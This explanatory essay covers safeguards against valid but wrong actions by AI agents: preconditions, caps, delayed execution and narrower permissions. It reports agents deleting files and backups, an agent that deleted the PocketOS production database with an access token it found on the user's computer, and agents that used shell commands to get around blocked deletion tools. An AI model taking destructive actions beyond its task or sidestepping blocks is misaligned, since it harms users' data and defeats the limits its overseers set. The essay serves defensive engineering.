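*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study of agents that work on files, gives some idea of what valid but wrong actions look like outside a benchmark. It covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe demonstrated attacks, and 83 describe weaknesses that had not yet caused harm.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* identifies the model as a cause in 168 reports. In 130 of these, the model's action did not match what the user intended. The table divides them by type, and a report can appear in more than one row.

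| Wrong action | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | The user asked the agent to archive files, and it deleted them |
| Wrong scope | 50 | The user asked it to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code |
| Incorrect tool use | 27 | It tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory |

The last example is the clearest case of a valid but wrong action. On many systems "~" is shorthand for the home directory, so the command was well formed and the computer did exactly what it specified. The first two look more like misunderstandings of the request, but the categories don't show whether the model misread the user or understood the request and then planned badly.

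A list of allowed actions limits the worst outcome only if nothing on the list can produce the same effect as a blocked action. In 77 of the reports, the software that ran the agent controlled its file tools but also let it run shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. When the software blocked the deletion tool, for example, the agent could use the shell's `rm` command instead.

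### Safeguards around a wrong refund

Where a list of actions does limit the worst outcome, a developer can calculate the most that wrong actions will cost on average. If an agent chooses a wrong action with probability e, and no action on its list can cost more than L, then

expected loss per request ≤ e · L

With a 2% error rate and a maximum loss of $100, the average loss is at most $2 per request. The table shows how several safeguards would handle the $50 refund that should have been $15.

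| Safeguard | Effect on the $50 refund |
|---|---|
| The order must exist and belong to the caller | None |
| The refund must not exceed the price paid | Blocks it if the order cost less than $50 |
| No refund may exceed $100 | None, but no misheard refund can cost more than $100 |
| Staff can reverse a refund | The shop can recover $35 if someone notices |
| Refunds wait 48 hours | Someone has two days to notice before the money leaves |
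| The agent can refund only this caller's orders | None, but the agent can't affect other customers |

Only the first two are preconditions, which are facts that must be true before an action runs. Checking them can detect an error, while the others reduce the harm it causes.

### Preconditions

Some preconditions test whether the things named in a call exist. In *ToolGate* (2026), such checks stopped agents from using made-up file identifiers and folder paths, and from taking steps out of order, such as changing a file before obtaining permission. *StateMirror* (2026) describes an agent that tried to search lines 100 to 1200 of a file. The tool expected a file name after the search term, so it would have treated "100" as the name. Before running the call, the check looked for a file called 100 and found none.

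Other preconditions enforce a company's rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied a simulated airline whose tools would carry out any well-formed request, including cancellations that company policy prohibited. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error. The unauthorised writes in SpeechGym were similar.

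The researchers added four small programs, which they call gates, that read the database before each change. One gate blocked a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken made the booking eligible. The share of tasks completed rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat of the experiment produced almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's share rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a smaller test that the researchers did not repeat.

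Nearly all of the improvement with GPT-4o-mini came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. Another gate was correct only 5% of the time, so developers need to test each rule separately. The gates added little in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own rules.

A gate of this kind checks whether an action follows a rule, not whether it matches the user's request. Suppose a caller has two bookings and the agent is about to cancel the wrong one. If that booking is not eligible for cancellation, the gate will block the call, even though it wasn't designed to detect misunderstandings. If both bookings are eligible, it will let the cancellation through. After a gate blocks a call, the agent still has to find the right action. On the tasks where gates intervened, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, so it still failed about two-thirds of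 them.

### Caps

The best-known examples of voice systems without sensible limits come from fast-food restaurants. The BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* (2025) describes a customer who seemingly crashed the chain's ordering system by asking for 18,000 cups of water. The system heard the order correctly, and a limit on quantity would have rejected it. According to the same article, McDonald's withdrew its own voice system in 2024 after it misinterpreted orders, adding bacon to one customer's ice cream and hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets to another's order.

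The nugget order is a real deployment failure of the kind this argument predicts, since nuggets were on the menu and the system could accept an order for them. A cap of, say, $60 would have kept the bill down, but the order would still have included nuggets the customer didn't want. No cap would have helped with the bacon, because one serving is a normal quantity. These stories don't show how common such errors are. Taco Bell told the BBC that its system had successfully processed two million orders.

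A cap on each action doesn't limit the total either. If an agent handles 10,000 refunds a day and overpays 1% of them by an average of $35, the shop loses $3,500 a day even though no refund exceeds $100. A second cap on the daily total would limit that loss, and reaching it unusually early might alert someone to the problem.

A harder problem is that a cap can only limit a quantity. If a model books a room for the wrong day, no value in the tool call is too large. The harm depends on who misses the meeting, and the call doesn't include that information.

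### Undo and delay

If an action is easy to reverse, the user can recover from any misunderstanding they discover in time. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026) reports that an AI asked only to renumber pages deleted a year of lecture notes and a current syllabus belonging to William Baude of the University of Chicago. The deletion was valid but badly wrong, and it ended as an inconvenience because Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox.

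Another deletion in September 2026 ended worse because it also removed what was needed to recover the files. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's working files. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian account based on TechRadar's reporting, explains how. The developer had told the agent to work on a test copy and leave the originals alone. The copy contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the live files, and the agent followed them when it cleaned up. It also deleted the saved versions that the developer's version-control system needed to restore the files. The agent had apparently understood the request but misunderstood the folders, and this case also shows that an agent must not be able to delete the backups.

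In the study of 290 reports, 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved permanent loss. Some actions, such as revealing a password, can't be undone. For file changes, the researchers built YoloFS, a file system that sets an agent's edits aside until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the job and left them for the user to review.

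Those three tasks show the weakness of relying on the agent to undo its own mistakes. An agent that believes the user wants Tuesday will see a Tuesday booking as a success, even if it could easily reverse it. Someone who knows the user wanted Thursday has to check the booking.

Delayed execution gives that person time. Its value became clear in April 2026, when an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task and reports a 30-hour outage.

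Railway, the hosting company, published its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent sent a properly authenticated request to delete the storage volume, and Railway's system treated it like any other program's request because it looked the same as a legitimate one. The agent had done more than misread a request, since nobody had asked for a deletion. It had decided that deleting the volume would help fix an unrelated problem, and it used an access token it had found on the user's computer.

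Railway already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions that customers made on its website, but not those requested by a program. Earlier that month, a customer who had lost a volume through the programming interface asked for help in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, and an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that the delay now applied to both kinds of deletion. The company also recovered PocketOS's data.

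The delay causes problems for people who intended the deletion. In another support thread, *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer had deliberately deleted a service and wanted to reinstall it. The old volume still counted towards their storage limit, and they had no way to delete it sooner.

Delay also helps only if someone discovers the mistake before the delay ends. PocketOS was bound to notice the loss of its database, but a caller whose room is booked for the wrong day may not find out for two weeks. A developer can make discovery more likely by sending a text message that names the weekday. This gives the caller a second chance to notice the mistake, regardless of how clearly either side heard the other.

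### Narrower permissions

The token in the PocketOS case gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or to one environment within it, such as a test version of the service. If the agent had had a token for only the test version, Railway would have refused to delete the live database even if the agent had misunderstood its task just as badly. Abdelwahab acknowledges that Railway's setup process had made the broad token the easiest to create.

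Permissions limit what an agent can affect, but they don't prevent mistakes within those limits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* makes this point about sandboxes, which confine an agent to certain folders but still let it delete anything inside them. A sandbox that is too tight also blocks legitimate work, so some users switch it off.

In *VAmoS Part Deux*, the electricity company's tools refused to open any account until the caller passed an identity check, and then worked only on that caller's account, whatever the model wrote. Of the calls that the benchmark graded, agents respected this restriction in 99.0% but made exactly the right changes to the account in only 54.8%.

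The first figure is slightly inflated, because an agent that never got past the identity check also counted as respecting the restriction. The second includes changes that agents failed to make as well as wrong ones. Even so, in 44.4% of calls the restriction held but the account changes were wrong or missing.
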